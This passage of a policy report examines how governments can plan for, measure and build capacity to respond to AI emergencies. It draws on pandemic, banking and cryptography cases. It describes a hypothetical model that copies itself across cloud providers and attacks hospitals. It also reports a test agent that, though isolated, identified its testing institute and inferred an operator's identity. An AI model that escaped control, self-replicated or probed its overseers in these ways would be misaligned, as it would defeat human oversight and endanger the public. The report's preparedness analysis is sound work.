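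Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have hotlines to one another, and diplomats to draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Their best example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a family of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move relatively quickly once they wanted a deal. The paper also concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation if it hurts all the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, and competent institutions already exist. It bases this on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19. COVID-19 was global and urgent, but governments disagreed about its origin and blamed one another.

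Three cases are too few to establish a rule. By these criteria, an AI emergency could go badly, because the country whose company built the model would be easy to blame.

### Recovery and the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). They had told the US government first and named no algorithms. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's NCSC, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber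 agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

This went much better than the response in July. The developers' own tests found the problem, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that testing is part of preparedness. The developers knew whom to tell, and the agencies they told employ cryptographers who could judge the claim. Most importantly, there were already new standards to switch to. NIST had published the first of them in 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016.

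The case was also unusually favourable. The companies came forward voluntarily, and no attacker was waiting. Replacing cryptography throughout an economy takes years, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027. But NIST had already designed the new standards to withstand quantum computers, and they turned out to help against mathematical discoveries by AI as well.

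### The influenza plan

Britain's pandemic preparations are an example of the opposite. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government planned for one. But people could spread COVID-19 without symptoms, which the plans had not anticipated, and a response focused on the visibly ill would miss many infectious people. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

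British officials had ranked a pandemic first among threats, and they were right that one was coming, but they made the mistake of preparing for only one kind. A plan for AI emergencies could fail in the same way if, for instance, it assumed that a dangerous model would cause visible damage early on.

Ranking risks by likelihood also leaves out risks that officials cannot estimate. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. In the United States in the 2000s, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

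### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues propose that officials start by asking what they would need to be able to do to respond to many different AI emergencies, because they cannot predict which one will happen. Defence and homeland security planners already work this way, and the paper adapts their method to AI.

The first step is to build a library of scenarios. The researchers chose four classes of threat and gave each class three yes-or-no questions, or axes. The answers can combine in eight ways, so each class allows up to eight scenarios.

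| Class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have the authority to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have the authority to use the AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the capability? |
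| AI and cyber attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Planners have to look for a scenario that fits every combination, including those they find unlikely, which protects against another influenza plan. Where several scenarios fit, they choose a more severe one. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number in its library.

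Next comes a list of 65 response capabilities. Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "compute", which would mean cutting off the computers a model is using. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
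- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?

The rater also scores effectiveness (E) and harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. Each scenario has a severity (S) from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human existence). The scales are coarse because a handful of raters is too few to justify finer ones.

### One scenario, step by step

The paper briefly mentions a model that copies itself from its developer to rented cloud computers. The timetable and ratings here are invented to show how the method works. Only one company has the model, the harm is tangible and the AI has not been improving itself, so the scenario belongs to the loss-of-control class. At hour 0 the model copies itself to an American cloud provider. The developer notices at hour 12 and calls the government. On day 3 the model spreads to providers in other countries, and on day 10 it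 begins attacking hospitals around the world. The scenario has a severity rating of 2.

To assess the ability to cut off the computers, for example, the rater looks for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The method tells raters to assume that capabilities that should come earlier, such as the government's own monitoring, are missing. Hour 0 therefore fails because nobody in government knows about the need, while hour 12 meets all the conditions.

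At hour 12, cutting off one provider's machines would end the crisis, so the rater scores effectiveness as 3. Nothing else would stop the model, so the capability is necessary. Some of the provider's other customers would lose service, so side effects score 2. The action stays equally effective until day 3, so the rater considers whether the government could improvise it by then. An unprepared government would have about two and a half days to find the right machines, establish its legal authority and get the provider to act. That is probably too little time, so the capability is not deployable without preparation.

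A government then chooses a decision rule that reflects its priorities.

| Decision rule | Requirement | Does cutting off the computers qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, E at least 2, X at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | E at least 2, X = 1 | No, because other customers lose service |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, E at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, E at least 2, S = 3 | No, because humanity would survive |

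Repeating this for every scenario gives the share of scenarios in which the capability qualifies under each rule. The government then prepares the capabilities with the highest shares.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices. If it took nine days, as OpenAI did in July, the model would already be in several countries. Cutting off one country's computers might then rate only 2 for effectiveness, and the capability would no longer qualify as decisive.

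### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that 12 of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. The shortfall was worst for loss of control. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but could not improvise it. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyber attacks. The last two are presumably lower because governments already have agencies that deal with outbreaks and hackers.

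Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, all of them irreplaceable. If that is right, a government that had built 11 of the 12 might still fail, and partial preparation would be much less useful than it appears. Twelve was the maximum, though, and the number required varied about as much within a class of scenario as between classes. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, and one scenario about winning a race to advanced AI had none.

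Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends the crisis. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or close to it under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, though, coordinating institutions qualified in just one of 28 scenarios (4%), while stopping a model at the point where people use it led with nine (32%).

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could begin preparing before it had settled its attitude to risk, because most of the rules produced similar rankings. But the rules overlap so much that similar rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Every rule requires an effectiveness of at least 2, and any capability that passes "do no harm" or "decisive only" in a scenario also passes "no regret". The decisive-only rule, which requires the highest effectiveness, changed the order considerably.

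The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the pilot. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each item, instead of consulting a panel of experts. When no state has attempted something, the rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. The researchers also chose to give every scenario equal weight, and another team might choose different classes and axes and get different results. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would require each rater to assess 1,820 pairings. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says that someone would first have to check them against human experts.

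The method also doesn't measure what any real government can do. "Deployable" means deployable by a hypothetical competent state, and none of the five rules accounts for what a country already has. A government that followed the ranking alone could spend money on something it already did well. The method gives no guidance on when to start building a capability that takes years.

Even so, the method covers more ground than the earlier work. Mengesha and colleagues say that RAND's plan, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report and the study by Wasil and colleagues each examine one class of problem in depth and leave out the rest. The method also addresses the problem that Mengesha had earlier described in companies' safety frameworks, which assume that prevention will work. The researchers recommend two cheap measures that a government could take immediately. It could name a lead institution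 for each class of crisis, and check which people at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators it could reach in an emergency. Both would be worth doing even if all the pilot's ratings were wrong.

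## Attempts to measure institutional capacity

A government can use capability-based planning to decide what to prepare, but not to judge whether it has succeeded. Ministers have nothing like a Zero Energy score for this. Institutional capacity may be inherently hard to score, or people may have put less effort into scoring it.

Several indices already attempt to measure institutional capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes some of them, including the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 governments, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which uses 68,138 data points from 135 countries and jurisdictions. Such indices are limited by what they measure. Some measures count inputs, such as staff and budgets, while others check documents, such as laws and emergency plans. Few require an institution to perform a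 task under test conditions.

Inputs such as staff and funding are easy to count. A very low figure is informative, since an agency without engineers cannot check a developer's engineering, but a high figure is much weaker evidence of capacity. The EU AI Office's headcount included lawyers and administrators, and an agency that wanted to look expert could give some of these employees technical job titles. CAISI's steady appropriation did not reflect the turnover among its leaders.

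### Counting documents in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a detailed attempt to measure countries' readiness for frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from universities, standards bodies and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

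The researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries. They then used fixed rules to convert the answers into grades from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators, grouped under six dimensions. They treated an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements" and gave no country an overall score.

| Dimension | Grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator, with the number of countries at S or A |
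|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to implement policy (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
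| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Fewer than 40% of the countries, so nine at most, had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety auditing. Institutions were stronger than testing on this measure, which counts against the view that governments have built up testing and neglected institutions. But the strong result for institutions is largely due to technical standards, where 16 countries got an S or an A. Only seven got those grades for resources and the ability to implement policy, which is much closer to what critics mean by capacity.

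The grading rules also give credit for things that governments did not do. A country gets an A for adversarial testing if domestic institutions have published the results of attacks on a particular model and an evaluation of a complete system or agent. A company's system card can meet the first requirement, and an academic paper can meet the second. A country with one AI company and one good university department could therefore get an A even if no government official understood either document.

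Yes-or-no questions also hide differences in scale. One question is whether a country has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, so CAISI and the much better funded UK AISI would both count as a yes. Similarly, a government can get an A for emergency response with a plan that covers AI, an agreement between agencies and one exercise, even if the exercise went badly.

The researchers did not treat the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone had applied it, and several of the top grades require a record of enforcement or of a response to a real incident. They also warn that a "No" means only that they found no evidence, so a government that works effectively in secret will still look unprepared.

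### Grading laws and arrangements

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, handles missing evidence better by separating provisions that a thorough search shows to be absent from those the assessor cannot judge, for example because the document is untranslated. The assessor scores an absent provision 1 out of 5, but leaves a provision they cannot judge out of the average and reports the gap.

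The framework has 25 criteria in five categories. Assessors must cite the text that supports each score, and they judge a rule's legal force separately from its detail. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would get a 5 on legal force alone, and Singapore's voluntary framework would get a 2. Prabhakar and colleagues point out, however, that voluntary guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a vague statute.

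An overall score could still conceal a failure of capacity. Each category carries 20% of the total by default, and institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so its weight is

20% ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3%

A country that scored 1 for institutional capacity and 5 for everything else would get about 4.87 out of 5 overall. Readers of the framework are meant to start with the category scores, but the country would still score 4.33 in the category that includes institutional capacity. Public trust, one of five criteria in another category, has a weight of 4%, more than institutional capacity. A real country with such weak institutions would probably lose marks for enforcement and resources too.

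An acknowledged limitation of the framework is that it assesses what governments have written down, so it can overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces and underrate an agency that works well without detailed published rules. Nobody yet knows how far two assessors would agree, because the framework has not been applied to a country's full set of policies by several people working independently.

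*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) assesses working arrangements instead of whole countries. It rates six of them as strong, adequate, strained or failing on legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from domination, allocation of authority to the right level, and resilience. Corrigibility here means that somebody outside can correct, restrict or stop the AI system. The paper rates the American regulator of medical devices "strong" on both accountability and corrigibility, but UK AISI "failing" on corrigibility because it cannot demand changes to a model or block its release.

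That rating describes UK AISI's legal position accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with another rating in the same study. Rost rates the companies' voluntary commitments as only "strained" on corrigibility because companies can correct their own models. They can still do so when UK AISI tests those models, so adding a government laboratory should not lower the rating. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably call the voluntary commitments "failing" too.

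The resilience ratings are also hard to compare, because regulators with decades of experience have had time to show their faults, while new ones can still be judged on their planned structure. The device regulator is rated "strained", partly because it lost about 15% of its workforce. The EU AI Act is rated "adequate" because its many bodies could cover for one another, although most were not yet operating.

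Rost acknowledges that one person made all 36 ratings. Rost also notes that the arrangements governing the most capable AI tend to be the most weakly designed, so the study does not show whether the AI's capability or the weak design causes the poor ratings.

### The Global Health Security Index

Public health offers a better test of capacity indices, because a pandemic began soon after one was published. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*, researchers used public data to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second.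 Yamey and Wenham noted in Time that the first suspected COVID-19 case was announced 45 days after the index was published. The United States and the United Kingdom both went on to have severe outbreaks.

NTI responded in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The average score of 40.2 fits that description, but the US score of 83.5 could suggest that the country was well prepared.

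An early comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020), found that better-prepared countries had slightly more deaths per million people, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID-19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 20 studies, many of which looked at several outcomes.

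| Outcome | Studies | Better in high-scoring countries | No clear link | Worse in high-scoring countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Transmission | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deaths among known cases | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One study of deaths appears in two columns because its result reversed over time. The row for confirmed cases is also misleading, because the review counts more cases as a worse outcome even though a country that tests widely will confirm more of them.

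The index's defenders build on that last point. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts with modelled estimates of the true totals. High-income countries recorded about 28% of their infections and 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, against 0.45% and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. At equal infection rates, the high-income countries would have reported about 63 times as many cases per person. Age also distorts the comparison, because rich countries have older populations and COVID-19 mostly killed older people.

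With both corrections and an adjustment for income, the relationship reversed. A country with a 10% higher score had an age-adjusted death rate about 16% lower 100 days into its epidemic and 10% lower after 300 days, though the later estimate was only borderline significant. The earlier *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. According to the GHS Index team's summary of that paper, the vast majority of well-prepared countries had lower death rates. Both papers had at least one author from NTI, which helped make the index.

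Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* (2022) attributes most of the paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores correlated with more deaths early in 2020 (r = 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (r = −0.55).

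These corrections do not settle the matter. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a Lancet study of 177 countries that also adjusted for age, income and under-reporting, found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infections or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a much better predictor. If the association is causal, the world might have had 40% fewer infections had trust between people reached Denmark's level everywhere.

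The latest study suggests that the index partly measures how developed a country is. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that high scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 across 59 countries. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the general "risk environment" were significantly associated with excess deaths.

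Jang and colleagues and the 2024 defence both relied mainly on the index's 2021 edition. The GHS Index team said it had revised that edition after seeing what happened in the pandemic, so its fit with the death figures is weaker evidence that the index can predict outcomes than the 2019 edition's fit would be. Devex's *World 'dangerously unprepared' for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021) reported that the United States ranked first again in 2021.

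The index probably reflects some broad differences between countries, especially in their ability to detect disease. It was no use to an American official who wanted to know whether the United States was ready. Because it relied on public data, a government could also improve its score by publishing a plan it had never practised.

An AI index would be much harder to check than a pandemic-preparedness index. COVID-19 hit nearly every country within months, and researchers still disagree about whether preparedness scores predicted how well countries coped. No AI emergency has tested so many governments at once. Even if one struck all 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

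### The bank stress tests of 2009

Early in 2009, investors did not trust American banks' accounts. The Federal Reserve and other regulators told the 19 largest banking groups to estimate their losses over two years if the recession deepened, with unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Supervisors challenged the estimates, compared the banks with one another and published each bank's results in May. They estimated total losses at about $600 billion and told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion.

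All 19 banks held more capital than the rules required at the end of 2008, so they would all have passed a checklist. The stress test instead estimated how much capital each bank would have left after two bad years. The results had consequences because the Treasury had promised to put capital into any bank that could not raise what it needed privately.

Whoever sets a stress test can make it too easy. The supposedly severe scenario in the 2009 US test assumed lower unemployment than the 9.3% the country averaged that year. Banks can also negotiate their results. The Wall Street Journal reported that regulators initially put Bank of America's capital shortfall at more than $50 billion before settling on $33.9 billion. European regulators tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later, the country needed an international rescue, largely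 because of its banks' losses.

Bank supervisors could express every loss in dollars and run a test on paper without disturbing the bank. A government's ability to handle an AI emergency is harder to test because it has no such common unit, and much of it depends on how particular people behave under pressure.

### Exercises as measurement

Exercises are the closest equivalent for governments, and they had found serious weaknesses in both countries at the top of the 2019 index. In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, British officials spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The American health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Its draft report described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and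 shortages of protective equipment. The draft is dated October 2019, the same month the index ranked the United States first.

A checklist can show that a country has a lead agency, but the Crimson Contagion exercise showed that officials did not agree on which agency it was. Crimson Contagion and Cygnus both assumed influenza, as Britain's plans did, so neither tested readiness for a different kind of pandemic. Much of the work that the Cygnus report recommended was also unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, and the British government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a leak.

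Exercises on AI have produced less to measure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two in 2024, in which officials and companies discussed how they would respond to security incidents involving AI. The agency used the exercises to write a playbook for sharing information, which it published in January 2025. The playbook is useful to anyone who has to report an incident, but it contains no grades for the participants, so an outsider cannot tell whether they responded well or whether a later group did better.

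Organisers who want an exercise to succeed can usually ensure that it does by announcing the date in advance, choosing a familiar scenario and putting their best people on duty. If that fails, they can change the rules. In the American military's Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, the retired general playing the enemy sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next.

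Institutional capacity is hard to measure partly because of the nature of institutions. Testers can easily run a model a dozen times from the same starting point. A government exercise takes months to prepare, and the officials who take part learn from it, so the next exercise measures a slightly different institution. That learning is the main reason to hold exercises, but it makes the results harder to compare.

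A government could measure parts of its readiness cheaply. An independent examiner could telephone a ministry without warning at two in the morning, report an imaginary model escape, and time how long it takes to reach someone with the legal authority to order a data centre to shut down. A minister could understand the result, in minutes, as easily as a test score. The drill would also reveal problems that an index of published plans cannot, such as an out-of-date telephone list.

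As with tests of models, a bad result would prove more than a good one. Even if officials met the target time in five separate drills, their chance of failure could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Officials could also learn to handle only the telephone call well, an example of Goodhart's law. The examiner would therefore have to vary the scenario and sometimes ask for an actual shutdown, on computers reserved for the drill. Publishing the response times, but not the telephone numbers, would let Parliament or Congress see whether response times were improving.

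## Whether testing displaces institution-building or supports it

If a ministry took an hour to answer an examiner's telephone call, it would know that it was badly prepared, but not why. Critics blame such poor preparation on the attention that governments give to evaluations. Testing could displace institution-building or support it, and there is little direct evidence for either hypothesis.

Testing and institution-building may compete. Money, skilled staff and ministers' time are limited, so whatever goes to a testing laboratory can't go to regulators or emergency planners. They may instead support each other. A test result is more useful if someone has the authority to act on it, and people who run tests learn things that other officials need to know.

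| | If they compete | If they support each other |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Testing budgets grow while other budgets for AI oversight shrink or stand still | Test results help officials win money for other work |
| Staff | Laboratories hire experts who would otherwise work elsewhere in government | Laboratories attract new people, who then advise other departments |
| Political attention | Ministers point to tests when somebody asks about preparation | Alarming results make ministers ask about preparation |

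If budgets for testing and for institutions rise together, that would not prove that testing supports institution-building, because a government that has become more worried about AI may spend more on everything. Specific cases would be more informative, such as a warning or hire that can be traced back to the laboratory, or a plan that ministers dropped because they had already paid for tests.

Both hypotheses can be true at once. In the multitask model, tests were worthless without preparation, but an agency that got extra credit for tests took effort away from preparation.

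### A three-step model

Suppose a government can stop a danger only if somebody detects it, somebody with authority decides to act, and the response works. The chance of stopping it is then

detection × decision × response

where each number is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The table uses invented numbers for two countries and shows what happens when each improves one step by 0.1.

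| | At the start | Better detection | Better decision | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, weak institutions (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.135 | 0.16 | 0.144 |
| Poor tests, strong institutions (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The two countries start about equally safe but should spend their money differently. Improving a step by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other two steps, so the gain is largest at the weakest step. The first country gains 0.04 from better decisions and 0.015 from better detection. It should therefore work on decisions unless that improvement costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the one in detection.

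The steps also support each other. Once the first country has improved its decisions, the same improvement in detection raises the chance of stopping the danger by 0.02 instead of 0.015. If the people it hires to run tests also advise ministers, and both steps improve by 0.1, that chance rises to 0.18.

The weakest step depends on the danger as well as the country. It was the decision when the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and detection when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though improving detection would have meant monitoring OpenAI's logs rather than testing its models.

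### Limiting harm without a test

A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients after a cyber attack on the electricity grid, whether or not anyone tested the model that helped the attackers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for measures like this, which reduce the harm from AI without changing what models can do or who has them.

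They divide adaptation into three kinds and illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot the emails and by letting very few of them see its most sensitive files. It can prepare a *remedy* by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

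Adaptation adds a second path to the model. Suppose the first country also has a 0.2 chance of limiting the harm by such means, whatever happens in the other three steps. Its chance of either stopping the danger or limiting the harm is

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.296

Adding 0.1 to the new path raises this to 0.384, while the best of the earlier improvements, better decisions, raises it to 0.328. The new path also gives the larger gain in the second country, where the result is 0.390, against 0.354 for better detection. Adaptation does well because it can still help in the large majority of cases where the three steps fail.

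The comparison makes adaptation look better than it is, though, because it counts limiting a harm as equal to preventing it and assumes that every improvement costs the same. Real measures also work only against particular dangers, so a generator, for example, would not help against an engineered virus.

Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as models get cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A government can test the models of a few large companies, but once small firms and individuals can train dangerous models, supervising everyone able to do so would be impractical and oppressive.

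Adaptation still depends partly on testing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which a society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. Tests before release are one source of information for identifying risks. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies and governments test models together before release.

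Governments can justify some protective measures without test results. Backup power is also useful in a storm, and practice restarting the grid helps a city recover from a blackout whatever the cause. Officials can start on such measures immediately and use test results to choose among more specialised ones.

### Measurement as the start of public capacity

The idea that testing builds capacity is older than the safety institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments continuously measure AI systems and their effects. They wanted governments to do much of the work themselves, because staff who had learned to analyse AI would advise other departments and deal with companies on more equal terms. Whittlestone and Clark thought these indirect benefits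 might be even greater than those of the measurements themselves.

Their best example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, which built on a dataset and methods from NIST, found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. The next year NIST published its own tests of more than a hundred systems, with 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. NIST's public measurement work had helped outside researchers find a problem, and the agency had the staff to investigate it on a much larger scale.

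Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was much broader than today's tests for dangerous capabilities. They wanted officials to track which industries were adopting AI, who controlled the computing power, and what harm AI systems were already causing. They did not expect governments to get the privileged access to companies' models that the safety institutes now use for a large part of their work. A government could therefore have an excellent testing laboratory and still lack most of what they recommended.

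They also foresaw that the plan might fail if a government created a "measurement body" with no good connection to the officials who make decisions. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for. They predicted that governments without a measurement system would be surprised by new products and respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The order against Fable 5 was an executive decision rather than a law, but it was hurried and imprecise, and it came from a government that had been testing models for well over a year. A poor connection between testers and decision-makers explains this better than a lack of measurement does.

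Dean Ball, who later argued for regulating AI companies rather than models, makes a different case for measurement in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system to handle patient records. The state regulator's guidance effectively tells the chief to do a good job and write a report about it. Neither knows what a good job would be, so the safest course is to make the report as long as possible. Ball argues that better evaluations would let regulators write specific rules and let businesses know when they had complied. He thinks a federal institute with no regulatory power could publish the tools for building such tests.

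This is a good answer to Pahlka's cautious managers, who demand every security measure because they cannot tell which ones matter. But it would help only if institutes tested more ordinary uses of AI, and Ball complains that evaluations focus too much on a few catastrophic risks.

Testing can also spread through government because agencies use AI themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) says that federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. It also describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product it was buying. A federal agency could not properly accept such a term for a high-stakes system, because White House guidance requires agencies to test and monitor these systems. An agency that follows the guidance needs people who can judge AI, even if it never sees a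 frontier model before release. But Ho and colleagues warn that evaluators will provide meaningful oversight only if they are independent and have enough resources, so testing also depends on the institutions it helps to build.

### What UK AISI has changed in government

Britain offers the best evidence that testing supports institution-building. Its Foundation Model Taskforce started work in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). UK AISI says it built an unusual structure so it could "operate like a startup" inside government, and its senior recruits include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Most of them probably would not have applied to a hospital or water regulator instead. The institute therefore seems mostly to have brought new experts into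 government rather than taken them from other departments, although its interim director came from GCHQ.

The AI Security Institute's staff do more than run tests. They have worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, and have studied 177,000 tools that AI agents use. The institute's Alignment Project, which has £27 million from several partners, supports 60 research projects on making AI systems behave as intended. In one experiment, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite their precautions, it identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Finding out how much its own systems reveal helps the institute prepare to contain a model in an emergency.

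The institute also advises decision-makers. One of its senior staff is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and it feeds evidence into regulation, according to Transformer. In a March 2026 answer to Parliament, published on Parallel Parliament, the government said that the institute shared its findings with departments to help them manage risks to critical infrastructure. The government also said that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities that the institute found before they released their models.

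Most of this evidence comes from the institute or from ministers, who have reason to praise it. The minister Kanishka Narayan described the work as "building scientific capability inside government" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Sharing findings with a department doesn't show that the department used them. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy is better evidence, because a test led another public body to change what it told British organisations.

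There is much less evidence that testing has improved Britain's ability to respond. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience judged that the government, in its third year of testing, still lacked adequate powers to intervene in an AI crisis. When an MP asked in February 2026 how departments coordinated their preparations for a loss of control, Narayan pointed to the institute's research. This is what the competition hypothesis predicts about political attention, since having a good laboratory gave the minister something to say in place of a plan. But one parliamentary answer proves little, and he might have had no plan even without the laboratory.

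Britain's experience therefore supports Whittlestone and Clark on expertise, and to some extent on decisions. It does not show that expertise leads to emergency powers or practised routines if nobody sets out to create them.

### CAISI and the need for political support

On paper, CAISI had many of the same advantages. Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in the city. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In November 2024, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it set up TRAINS, a task force of experts from several agencies, to test models for national security risks. Ho and colleagues cite the task force as a concrete response to a presidential order, but question how long such responses will last.

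They were right to doubt it. On the first day of the second Trump administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly new recruits. Nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation, according to Hyperdimensional, so the policy could have destroyed it. The office later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and the institute survived. In May 2026 the White House made CAISI take down its announcement of new agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI while officials finished the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. Its public reports stopped in June.

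This evidence does not suggest that testing crowds out the rest of government. Even the dispute over the executive order was about who should do the testing. Britain and the United States created their institutes at about the same time and for similar purposes, so the decision to test models cannot alone explain why one institute gained influence and the other lost it. A difference in political support is a more likely explanation. However, the comparison covers only two countries, and American officials have more at stake when they restrict a model because most leading developers are American.

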